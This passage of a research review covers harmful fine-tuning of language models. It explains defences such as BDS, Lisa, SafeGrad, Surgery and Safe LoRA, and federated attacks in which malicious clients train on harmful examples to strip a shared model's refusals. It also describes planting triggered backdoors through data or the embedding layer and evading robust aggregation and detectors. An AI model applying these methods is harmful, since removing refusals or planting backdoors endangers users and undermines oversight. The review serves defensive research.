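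Tests should limit both the usefulness a model loses to an attack and the usefulness it loses to the defence itself. TamperBench caps the loss from the attack, which rightly excludes attacks that leave the model incoherent. But it sets no minimum for the defended model's usefulness before the attack, so a defence that has already ruined the model can still look protective. Testers should also check how the defended model compares with the undefended one and whether it can still learn an ordinary task. For SEAM, they should report harmfulness and ability for the same attacked copy, because an attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable.

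Tests should use several random seeds and have several judges mark the answers, with human checks for each defence. The PATCHER results show that changing only the judge can widen a gap from a few points to thirty.

Finally, a test should report the cost of the cheapest successful attack. No defence so far has stopped a determined attacker, but one that raised the cost of removing refusals from a few dollars to many thousands would still stop some people. Kuo and colleagues come closest to measuring this by counting how many edited versions an attacker has to try. For SEAM on AdvBench, one well-chosen version was enough to reach an ASR of 84%.

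## Defences applied during and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service runs the training itself, so it doesn't have to rely on protection built into the weights. It can change how much each example counts, what the training optimises or which weight changes it keeps, and it can repair the model afterwards.

Most of these methods need a small set of trusted safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. Researchers usually test the methods on about 1,000 customer examples for a simple task, such as classifying sentiment or solving school maths problems, with harmful examples making up 5% to 25% of the total. They report task accuracy and a harmful score. In the studies of the Bayesian Data Scheduler, Antibody, SafeGrad and Surgery, the safety examples, the harmful examples and the main test requests all come from BeaverTails or an extended version of it, so the main results are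 weak evidence of how well these methods handle unfamiliar kinds of harm.

### Giving suspect examples less weight

A filter must either keep or discard each example. The Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, propose, instead gives each customer example a weight and keeps adjusting the weights as the model learns. In outline, the model minimises

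$$\sum_j \ell(s_j;\theta) + \sum_i \sigma_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta), \qquad \sigma_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_k e^{w_k}}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $s_j$ are the safety examples, $z_i$ the customer's examples and $\sigma_i$ their weights. After each step, BDS changes the underlying scores $w_i$ in proportion to

$$-\sigma_i\Big(\ell(z_i;\theta) - \sum_k \sigma_k\,\ell(z_k;\theta)\Big)$$

An example's weight rises if its loss is below the weighted average and falls if it is above. Suppose four examples have equal weights and losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The average is 1.0, so the first three scores rise a little and the fourth falls by three times as much. Because the model is also learning to refuse, compliant answers to harmful requests should keep a high loss and end up with little weight. The Bayesian part of BDS is that it adds random noise to the updates to sample a range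 of plausible weights.

With 20% harmful data in a sentiment task, ordinary fine-tuning gave Llama-2-7B a harmful score of 61.7%. BDS reduced the score to 1.3% and slightly raised accuracy, from 92.9% to 93.7%. The harmful score stayed below 2% even when every customer example was harmful. Reweighting can't explain that last result, because the weights always sum to one and can only shift influence from one harmful example to another. The 1,000 safety examples are probably the main reason the score stayed low.

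A high loss may also mean that an example is difficult or new to the model, so BDS could suppress the examples the customer wants the model to learn. Hu and colleagues found no sign of this on maths problems, where accuracy was 18.3% with BDS and 15.2% without it.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, compare each example's answer with a refusal. For a request $x$, a wanted answer $y$ and a generic refusal $y_r$, the score and weight are

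$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y_r\mid x)}, \qquad \text{weight} = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{batch}} e^{r/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. In a batch of two with $\tau = 1$, a maths problem that scores 2 and a harmful request that scores −1 would get weights of 0.95 and 0.05.

If the model's refusals weaken, harmful examples score higher and the weights stop protecting the model. Antibody therefore also prepares the model before the customer's fine-tuning job. One part of this preparation, similar to Booster, makes the gradients of harmful examples small. Another trains the model to keep refusing after a simulated harmful fine-tuning step.

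Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts on Llama-2-7B, using maths problems with 20% harmful data. The harmful score fell from 23.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 13.0% with the Booster-like preparation, 4.4% when they added the weights and 1.2% when they also added the refusal training. Accuracy rose from 10.9% to 15.1%.

Antibody did much worse on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Its harmful score was 24.2%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 11.4% for Lisa, an older defence. The AlpacaEval runs made 100 passes through the data instead of 20, but Antibody's harmful score on maths problems stayed below 10% even after 100 passes. Harmful requests resemble open-ended instructions more than they resemble maths problems, so they may be harder to separate from the AlpacaEval data.

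### Lisa and SafeGrad

*Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) changes the training objective. It starts from a method that alternates between training on safety data and customer data. On Llama-2-7B, with 10% harmful data in a sentiment task, the harmful score was 51.6% without safety steps and 46.0% with equal numbers of safety and customer steps. It was 48.4% with 100 safety steps for every 900 customer steps, which takes much less compute than an equal split.

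They suspected that the weights drifted too far towards one dataset before training switched to the other. Lisa therefore penalises the distance from the point of the last switch. Let $L_s$ be the loss on the safety data and $L_c$ the loss on the customer's data. Each cycle takes a limited number of steps towards solving

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ L_s(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \theta_t\|^2$$

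$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ L_c(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|\theta - \tilde\theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a model with one parameter, $L_s = \tfrac12\theta^2$ and $L_c = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, for which the best compromise is 0.5. If every phase runs to completion without a penalty, the parameter jumps between 0 and 1 and ends at 1, the worst of the two for safety. With $\rho = 4$ it settles into moving between 0.44 and 0.56. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the penalty lowered the harmful score by up to 6.5 percentage points compared with alternation alone, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points.

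Lisa weakens as the share of harmful data grows. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, attribute this to conflict between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. SafeGrad computes both gradients, $g_c$ and $g_s$, at every step. If their product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient and then adds the safety gradient:

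$$g_c' = g_c - \frac{g_c\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s, \qquad g = g_c' + g_s$$

Suppose $g_s = (1, 2)$ and $g_c = (3, -4)$. Their dot product is 3 − 8 = −5, so they conflict. The squared length of $g_s$ is 5, so the formula subtracts −5/5 = −1 times $g_s$ from $g_c$. This gives $g_c' = (4, -2)$, which is at right angles to $g_s$. Adding $g_s$ gives the final gradient, (5, 0).

With a step size of 0.01, an ordinary step along $g_c$ would lower the customer's loss by about 0.25 but raise the safety loss by 0.05. The SafeGrad step would lower the customer's loss by 0.15 and the safety loss by 0.05, so the model learns the task more slowly but its refusals improve.

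SafeGrad's safety loss compares the model's probabilities for every possible next token with those of the original model, instead of training on one fixed refusal. With only ten safety examples, this loss gave a harmful score of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when Yi and colleagues trained on fixed refusals. However, SafeGrad has to run the original model alongside the one being fine-tuned, and it used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as ordinary fine-tuning.

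In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on a sentiment task with 5% to 25% harmful data. As the share of harmful data increased, the harmful score rose from 34.9% to 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 13.1% to 44.5% with Lisa, but only from 3.3% to 4.2% with SafeGrad. SafeGrad's average accuracy was 93.7%, about half a point below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Harmless data causes little conflict, so the projection would rarely change much when fine-tuning on it. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature can damage refusals even without an initial conflict. But SafeGrad also adds a newly computed safety gradient at every step, which may correct such damage as it appears.

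### Surgery and attention sinks

In many language models, tokens direct a large share of their attention to a single token, usually the first, even when it carries little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, measured the average attention it receives in each attention head, one of the many parallel units that compute attention. For head $h$, let $d_h$ be this value on harmful requests with compliant answers minus its value on harmful requests with refusals. Surgery discourages positive differences by minimising

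$$L_c(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\max(0, d_h)$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of heads and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. A head with a value of 0.60 on compliant answers and 0.55 on refusals adds 0.05 to the sum. A head with values of 0.50 and 0.55 adds nothing.

Liu and colleagues tuned all the parameters of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on maths problems with up to 20% harmful data. Surgery lowered the average harmful score from 23.1% to 8.4%, and accuracy was 68.7%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 10% harmful data, it also lowered the score on harmful requests from other collections, from 28.8% to 9.5% on HarmBench and from 30.9% to 13.0% on SORRY-Bench. Surgery added about three minutes to an 11-minute run, whereas SafeGrad took nearly an hour and a half.

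The evidence that attention sinks cause harmful behaviour is much weaker than the evidence that the penalty works. When Liu and colleagues increased the harmful share from zero to 50% in models trained with Lisa, the number of heads with a positive difference rose only from 553 to 580. They also switched off such heads, but the paper contradicts itself on whether this made the model more or less harmful. The penalty may help simply because it trains the model to process compliant answers and refusals differently.

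### SaLoRA, Safe LoRA, SPLoRA and Antidote

Other defences act on the weights that fine-tuning changes. SaLoRA does so during training by keeping the adapter's update at right angles to directions that matter for safety. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors along those directions, the idea is

$$W' = W + (I - UU^{\top})AB^{\top}$$

If the only safety direction is (1, 0), for example, an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

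Li and colleagues, in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested SaLoRA on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with about 5,000 training examples. When 5% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) with ordinary LoRA was 96% on Llama and 94% on Qwen, and SaLoRA reduced it only to 84% and 88%. After training on harmless Alpaca data, SaLoRA had little damage to prevent, because the ordinary LoRA models still refused 95 and 99 of 100 harmful requests. Both SaLoRA models refused 99.

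Safe LoRA edits the adapter after training and needs no safety examples. It subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version, which gives a matrix $M$ for each layer. The projection onto the space that $M$'s columns span is

$$P = M(M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top}$$

Safe LoRA replaces an adapter's update $\Delta W$ with $P\Delta W$ if the two are too dissimilar. For example, if $M$ spans only the direction (0.6, 0.8), an update of (2, 1) projects to (1.2, 1.6). When $M$ is square and invertible, $P$ is the identity matrix and changes nothing, so the method works only if $M$ has a lower rank or $P$ is approximated.

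Safe LoRA assumes that changes within this space are safe. But the space also contains the update $-M$, which would exactly undo the alignment, and the projection would not change that update.

SPLoRA removes an adapter layer entirely if it differs too much from its projection. Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, measure the distance $d_i = \|\Delta W_i - P_i\Delta W_i\|$ for each layer $i$ and convert it to a score:

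$$\frac{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}{\text{IQR}(d)}\,(d_i - \bar d)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average distance and IQR is the spread of the middle half of the distances. SPLoRA removes the adapter from layers that score above a threshold, which returns them to the base model's weights. The fraction is the same for every layer, so ranking layers by score gives the same order as ranking them by distance. Larger updates tend to have larger distances, so SPLoRA partly just removes the adapter where it changed the model most.

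Ao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with one to eight billion parameters on 100 harmful examples mixed with 1,000 dialogue summaries or Alpaca instructions. Besides removing the selected layers, they tried replacing them with their projections, as Safe LoRA does. On the summary task, the version with replaced layers was the least harmful of all the tuned models and still performed the task well. Choosing the right layers may therefore matter more than removing them.

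Antidote prunes individual weights from the fine-tuned model. It runs harmful examples through the model and scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of the inputs it multiplies. A weight of 0.2 on inputs of size 5 (score 1.0) therefore outranks a weight of 0.5 on inputs of size 1 (score 0.5). Antidote then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, without retraining, but some of these weights may also matter for ordinary answers or for refusals. A provider, or the server in federated learning, can instead retrain the model on safety data.

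### Which gains survive in other tests

Several teams tested Lisa alongside newer methods. The table shows harmful scores after fine-tuning on the same sentiment task, SST-2.

| Tested by | Model | Harmful data | No defence | Lisa | SafeGrad | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 10% | 33.7% | 23.7% | – | BDS: 1.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 20% | 36.3% | 22.9% | – | Antibody: 1.5% |
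| Yi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5–25% | 53.1% | 50.2% | 2.9% | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10% | 34.2% | 18.7% | 16.1% | Surgery: 9.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | About 10% | 89.0% | 78.5% | – | – |

Lisa lowered the score in every case, but by amounts ranging from 3 to 16 percentage points. SafeGrad scored 2.9% in its developers' test and 16.1% in the test by Liu and colleagues, which is still less than half the undefended score. Yi and colleagues trained adapters, whereas Liu and colleagues trained every parameter and used a different judge. In all four tests by teams with a new method, that method had the lowest score. Only their own developers tested BDS, Antibody and Surgery here, so the lead of these methods is less certain than SafeGrad's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning.

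The ranking also changes with the task and the model. Liu and colleagues found that on maths problems, Lisa beat SafeGrad on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a harmful score of 14.8% against 18.5%. On Gemma-2-9B, SafeGrad scored 9.5%, but Lisa's score of 32.2% was worse than the 27.3% without any defence.

In June 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues criticised earlier studies of fine-tuning and safety as under-specified or too narrow. They pointed out that the SaLoRA and Safe LoRA experiments differed in the layers tuned, the training settings, and the requests and judges used to measure harm. They proposed choosing training settings by task accuracy, as a customer would, and only then measuring safety.

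They applied this approach to Safe LoRA with four models and four harmless tasks. When they picked the most accurate version of each tuned model, Safe LoRA lowered harmfulness in 11 of 16 comparisons and raised it in the other five. It also lowered accuracy in 11 of the 16. One of the largest reductions in harmfulness, from 48.7% to 5.8% on Qwen3-4B, is unreliable because the first figure includes the judge's errors on single-letter answers.

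Picking the safest Safe LoRA version instead lowered harmfulness in 15 of 16 comparisons, but sometimes greatly reduced accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7% on maths problems, compared with 68.5% after ordinary LoRA training and 45.9% before any tuning, so it had learned little of the task. The comparison also favours Safe LoRA, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues selected the ordinary LoRA models only for accuracy. Part of Safe LoRA's safety gain therefore remains, but it varies by model and often comes with lower accuracy. The study doesn't establish how Safe LoRA performs on harmful data or whether the other methods' gains would hold up.

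### Attacks from another phase

Defences that work against one kind of attack may fail against another. In a May 2026 study, Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different phases of fine-tuning, on models with one to four billion parameters. In two experiments, they planted a backdoor through the training data. Of the 440 examples, 20 (4.5%) taught the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then tried to remove the backdoor from the tuned model. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with the trigger present, before and after each repair.

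| Model | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote helped only Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the version of that model without safety training, it also raised the attack success rate without the trigger from 4% to 88%, perhaps because it pruned weights on which the model's few refusals depended. Antidote was designed to repair ordinary harmful fine-tuning, and its poor results against a backdoor don't show how well it does that. Safe LoRA was more consistent, but each test used only 50 requests, so its gains on the two 3-billion-parameter models amount to six and five requests.

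Safe LoRA did even less against a malicious adapter that Li and colleagues merged with a harmless one. ASR started between 90% and 96% and fell by at most four percentage points. Li and colleagues also tested BEAT, a detector for triggers in a model's inputs, on the backdoor introduced through the training data. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean inputs, it caught at most 2% of triggered inputs in any model.

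In the remaining experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the order. They first protected three models with Vaccine, RepNoise or BackdoorAlign, a method that ties refusals to a secret prompt. They then planted a backdoor in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors, so that a trigger would make the model label any sentence as negative. The trigger worked at least 98% of the time in all nine combinations of model and defence. Li and colleagues think the defences failed because they protect the inner layers, and the backdoor begins before those layers. But the defences are meant to protect refusals, and this backdoor changes a sentiment label, so they might have failed wherever it was planted.

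Repairing the model after fine-tuning was hardly more reliable. Li and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to six sentiment and news-topic classifiers with embedding backdoors. It removed the backdoor from one, but in three others the trigger still worked at least 99.8% of the time. In one of those three, a Qwen3-4B news-topic classifier, accuracy also fell from 90% to 58%. Antidote made almost no difference to any of the six Llama models they tested it on. Neither method edits the embedding layer, which Li and colleagues suggest checking directly for abnormal vectors.

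## How a few participants can undo safety in federated fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service can read the examples its customers upload, but the server in federated fine-tuning receives only the clients' updates. A client can therefore train on harmful examples and make the model that every other participant will use less likely to refuse harmful requests.

In the main studies, the attacker controls one or more clients and chooses their training data, but otherwise follows the protocol, training the adapter as instructed and sending the true result. The base model stays frozen, and the server and most clients are honest. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, call this kind of attack data poisoning and distinguish it from model poisoning, in which the attacker breaks into the client's software and sends whatever update it likes. Model poisoning can do more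 damage but is much harder to carry out on many devices.

Attacking the federated training makes sense when the target is the model that the other participants give to their own staff or customers. An attacker who only wanted a model without refusals could fine-tune the base model alone, since every client already has a copy.

### One attack, round by round

Suppose 15 hospitals with equal amounts of data tune a chat model on medical exam questions, and three of them are malicious. The server sends everyone the current adapter. Twelve hospitals train it on medical questions, and three train it on harmful requests with compliant answers. Each hospital's update gets a weight of 1/15, so the server computes

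$$\Delta\theta = 0.8\,\Delta\theta_{\text{honest}} + 0.2\,\Delta\theta_{\text{malicious}}$$

where each term on the right is the average update of that group. It adds the result to the adapter and sends the new version to all 15. The next round starts from a model that already refuses a little less.

A share of 20% may sound too small to matter, but the outcome depends on what the other 80% does. If the honest hospitals' data contain no harmful requests, their loss has no term that rewards refusing them. Let $b$ measure how far the model has moved from refusing ($b=0$) to complying ($b=1$). Suppose that in each round a malicious client's training covers half the remaining distance to 1, while honest training leaves $b$ alone. Then

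$$b_{t+1} = b_t + 0.2 \times 0.5\,(1-b_t), \qquad b_t = 1 - 0.9^t$$

The honest majority slows the attack but does not stop it. After five rounds $b$ is 0.41, and after twenty it is 0.88. With one malicious hospital out of 15, $b$ would reach 0.49 in twenty rounds.

Now suppose the honest hospitals' data do include refusals, and each honest client's training moves $b$ halfway back to zero. Then $b$ settles at 0.2, where the two groups' updates cancel out. Real training is more complicated, partly because harmless data can also weaken refusals. But the example shows why the content of the honest data matters as much as the number of attackers.

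Some evidence for this comes from federated training itself. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), a model tuned jointly by ten clients had a safety score of 95 when their training included safety data and 38.5 when it did not. The paper's main attack has the opposite effect, because malicious clients train on refusals to make the shared model refuse a topic of their choice.

Attackers with more data also get more weight. If the three malicious hospitals each had four times as many examples as an honest one, they would hold half the examples, and their share of the average would rise from 20% to 50%.

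### What averaging does to LoRA's two factors

With LoRA, the server usually averages the two thin matrices separately, although the model uses their product. Multiplying the averaged matrices generally gives a different result from averaging each client's product. For example, if each matrix were a single number and two clients returned the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 3), averaging the factors would give (2, 2), whose product is 4. The clients' own products are 1 and 9, which average to 5.

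Ma, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CFLoRA*, work out where the difference comes from. Let all clients start the round with the same $A$ and $B$, and let client $i$, with weight $w_i$, change them by $\Delta A_i$ and $\Delta B_i$. Both calculations agree on every term that contains only one of these changes. They differ in the last term, where averaging the factors gives

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\Delta A_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\Delta B_j\Big)^{\top} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_i w_i\,\Delta A_i\,\Delta B_i^{\top}$$

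The expression on the left multiplies one client's $\Delta A$ by another client's $\Delta B$. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls such products chimeric because no client trained the two parts together. According to Ma and colleagues, the error grows as clients' data differ more, and may also grow when clients train longer between averages.

So the malicious hospitals' 20% share is exact for each factor but only approximate for the model's weights. In the last term, products of two malicious changes get a weight of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and products of two honest changes get 64%. Products of one malicious and one honest change get the remaining 32%, and their effect on refusals is hard to predict. If the changes in each round are small, the whole term is small and 20% is still a good approximation.

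Several methods remove the error. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) adds the missing difference to the frozen weights, and CFLoRA trains only one of each pair of matching columns each round, so the last term is zero. These methods should improve ordinary learning, but they don't screen out attackers, because a server that averages perfectly still weights a malicious update in proportion to its data.

### Ye and colleagues' first demonstration

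Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, were the first to show that malicious clients could undermine safety alignment in this way. They simulated ten clients, three of them malicious, and gave each client 500 examples. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients at random. The honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations from either LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The malicious clients trained on harmful examples that were either taken from BeaverTails or written by another language model.

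Ye and colleagues tested the result on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and used a trained classifier, MD-Judge, to decide which answers were safe. When the honest clients used LMSYS-Chat, 66% of the answers were safe without an attack. That fell to 26% when the attackers used BeaverTails and to 11% when they used the machine-written examples. With WildChat, the share fell from 43% to 12% and 6% respectively. The abstract gives the reduction as 70%, but the largest fall in the main results is about 55 percentage points, or 83% of the original score.

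The attack left the model about as helpful as before. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to ordinary questions out of ten, the largest drop was from 4.75 to 4.40. When the honest clients' data mixed conversations with programming exercises, the attack cut the share of safe answers from 42% to 7.5%, and the model's score on a coding test fell from 17.1% to 14.6%.

Ye and colleagues started from the pre-trained version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety alignment, so any refusals the model had after training must have come mostly from the honest clients' conversations. Their attack therefore kept a model from learning to refuse, which is somewhat different from removing refusals it already had. The attack largely succeeded even though the honest clients' data was training the model to refuse.

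Ye and colleagues also looked for signs of the attack by comparing the updates from every pair of clients in a run with six honest and four malicious clients. The malicious updates did not form a separate group. The researchers' explanation is that both kinds of client train the model to behave in much the same way, by answering the question directly and in detail. Six robust aggregation rules gave little protection because they rely on detecting unusual updates.

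### PEFT-as-an-Attack

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack!*, Li and colleagues tested the attack on four models that already refused harmful requests: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tuned each with LoRA, (IA)³ and norm-layer tuning. Fifteen clients took part in every round. The honest clients trained on medical exam questions (MedQA) or maths problems (MetaMathQA), neither of which teaches a model to refuse, while the malicious clients trained on harmful examples from BeaverTails.

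Before tuning, every model had an attack success rate (ASR) below 4% on both AdvBench and a second set of harmful requests, JailbreakBench. With malicious clients present, LoRA raised the rate above 70% by round 20 in most cases. With (IA)³ and norm-layer tuning, the rate typically ended between 40% and 60%.

LoRA was also the most reliable of the three at teaching the medical questions, so it probably learns the harmful task more easily too. The result for (IA)³ is more surprising, because Zhang and colleagues found that it hardly affected refusals when an attacker tuned a model alone. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, any of which could explain the difference.

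The most detailed results are for Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct with LoRA, three malicious clients and plain averaging. The table gives its results before tuning and after 20 rounds.

| Honest clients' data | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, JailbreakBench | Medical accuracy | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.3% | 1.3% | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| Medical questions | 83.5% | 86.0% | 64.5% | 71.1% |
| Maths problems | 49.5% | 36.1% | 26.2% | 83.5% |
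| Six clients with each | 77.5% | 77.4% | 59.5% | 82.8% |

In every run, the model got better at the tasks the honest clients were training it for, so their accuracy checks would not have revealed the attack.

The attack was much less effective when all the honest clients trained on maths problems. Maths data also did little harm to refusals in most of the experiments on ordinary fine-tuning, so it may interfere less with the parts of the model that produce refusals. But medical accuracy fell by more than half in the federated run with maths data, so another explanation is that the model became worse at answering anything other than maths problems, including harmful requests.

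In a separate run, Li and colleagues removed the attackers partway through. Three malicious and nine honest clients first tuned three of the models with LoRA on medical questions, and ASR rose to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench within five rounds. After the malicious clients left, the honest clients trained for about five more rounds, and ASR did not change significantly. It fell only when new clients trained the model on safety data, which also reduced accuracy somewhat.

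The simple model of $b$ predicts this when honest data contain no refusals, because nothing moves $b$ in either direction once the attackers are gone. Attacks on a model's accuracy can behave differently. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the effect of poisoning clients once, at the start of training, may fade quickly. Honest data can correct mistakes in the task they cover, but training on medical questions does not teach a model to refuse harmful requests again.

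One table in the paper appears to contain a copying error. It lists the same parameter counts for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a total of 7.6 billion with LoRA, but the Llama model has only about three billion parameters. The error affects the reported share of trainable parameters for that model but not the attack results.

### Safe-FedLLM's measurements with more attackers

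Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the experiment of Ye and colleagues with different numbers of attackers. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama 2. There were again ten clients with 500 examples each, and three clients took part in each round. The table shows the percentage of answers to AdvBench that MD-Judge rated safe, for two of the four combinations of honest and harmful data.

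| Malicious clients | Llama, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | Llama, WildChat and machine-written | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails | Qwen, WildChat and machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 52.7 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| 20% | 20.8 | 6.5 | 66.9 | 32.3 |
| 30% | 14.8 | 5.8 | 44.2 | 26.4 |
| 40% | 7.3 | 6.0 | 39.8 | 25.6 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 4.4 | 24.4 | 15.4 |

On Llama, two malicious clients lowered the score from 75.8 to 20.8 with the first combination of data, and adding three more lowered it by only another 13 points. Qwen's score fell less, though two attackers with machine-written examples still cut it by about two thirds. Tao and colleagues did not test fewer than two attackers, so their results don't show how few are enough to lower the score.

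The measured drop in safety depends on the judge. When safety was scored by searching for refusal phrases, Llama fell from 90.8% without an attack to 60.8% with two malicious clients. That is a drop of 30 points, compared with 55 under MD-Judge. Phrase matching overstated the success of jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT comparison, but here it made the attack look weaker, possibly because an answer can include a warning or disclaimer and still give the harmful information.

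Tao and colleagues list their models without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Alibaba give their chat versions, so these were probably pre-trained models like the one Ye and colleagues used. If so, Li and colleagues still provide the best evidence that a federated attack can remove existing alignment. Tao and colleagues disagree with Ye and colleagues about detection, having found that a classifier trained for the purpose could tell malicious updates from honest ones.

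### From ten clients to a million

Shejwalkar and colleagues divide federated training into two kinds. In cross-device training, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or other devices, and only a small fraction take part in each round. In cross-silo training, the clients are two to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

The simulations provide little evidence about the first kind. Ye and colleagues tried 50 and 100 clients, and the share of safe answers still fell from about 55% to around 10%, but they kept 30% of the clients malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, has around a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic upper limit on the share of malicious clients for data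 poisoning, and 0.01% for model poisoning, because attackers have to buy or break into devices and then avoid detection.

With 0.1% malicious clients, the simple model of $b$ needs about 4,200 rounds to reach the level that three malicious hospitals out of 15 reach in 20 rounds. At that share, a little opposition would be enough to stop the attack. If 1% of all clients had data that included refusals, and they influenced $b$ as strongly in the opposite direction as the malicious clients, $b$ would never rise above 0.09. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody seems to have tested attacks on refusals with so few malicious clients.

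Random selection of clients is a weaker obstacle. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks that need several malicious clients in every round. If a server picks ten of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 to have a 99% chance that at least four of the ten are malicious. Attacks on refusals don't need a fixed number in each round. When Tao and colleagues ran their attack with two attackers among ten clients, it worked even though the server would have picked neither attacker in about 47% of rounds. Random selection makes the damage vary more from round to round, but it doesn't change the attackers' average share.

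Chen and colleagues also reran established poisoning attacks under more realistic conditions, with clients that differed in their data, computing power and connections. Several attacks lost much of their effect or visibly harmed the model's ordinary performance, and their success varied more over time. The study tested models for images, text and tables, but did not cover refusals. They recommend measuring an attack throughout training, which also makes sense for attacks that remove safety training, since a result from the final round may depend on which clients the server picked last.

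Small federations are closer to the simulations, and a federation of 15 hospitals is plausible. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning was completely ineffective at lowering accuracy in cross-silo training, even with plain averaging. They also think model poisoning is unlikely there, because participants have contracts with each other and their software is professionally maintained. Their first finding probably doesn't extend to refusals. An attack on accuracy has to overcome the honest participants' data, which train the model to give correct answers, but most of that data has no bearing on harmful requests. Contracts may deter a deliberate attacker, but they would not stop an organisation from accidentally contributing harmful examples in unfiltered records.

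The simulations are realistic at least in their use of plain averaging. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities, 11 of which offer no specific protection against malicious updates.

None of these studies reports anyone removing a language model's refusals through a real federated deployment. In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues named three deployments: Gboard, speech recognition for Apple's Siri, and credit-risk prediction at WeBank. None of these has refusals to remove. *Real-World Case Studies of Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, by Sonawane, Shinde and colleagues, uses documented incidents and academic research to discuss poisoning in healthcare, finance, connected devices and autonomous vehicles, but the chapter's abstract does not mention language models. Because such an attack would be hard to notice,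 the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance.

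## Defences for federated fine-tuning

In federated fine-tuning, the server can't read its clients' data, but it combines their updates and holds the finished model, so it can try to exclude malicious updates during training or repair the model afterwards. Honest clients can also filter their own data before training on it.

### How robust aggregation rules work

With plain averaging, one client can move the shared adapter a long way by sending a very large update. Robust aggregation rules limit that influence. *PEFT-as-an-Attack!* (Li et al.) tests four of them: the median, the geometric median, DnC and ClippedClustering.

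The median rule looks at each parameter separately and takes the middle value. If five clients send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 for a parameter, the average is 22 but the median is 3. The geometric median treats each update $\Delta\theta_k$ as a point in space and chooses the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_z \sum_k \|z - \Delta\theta_k\|$$

A distant update pulls on this point no harder than a nearby one, so a minority of attackers can't drag it arbitrarily far.

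DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, discards whole updates. The server finds the direction $v$ (a vector of length one) along which the updates vary most and gives each client the score

$$s_k = \big((\Delta\theta_k - \bar\Delta)\cdot v\big)^2$$

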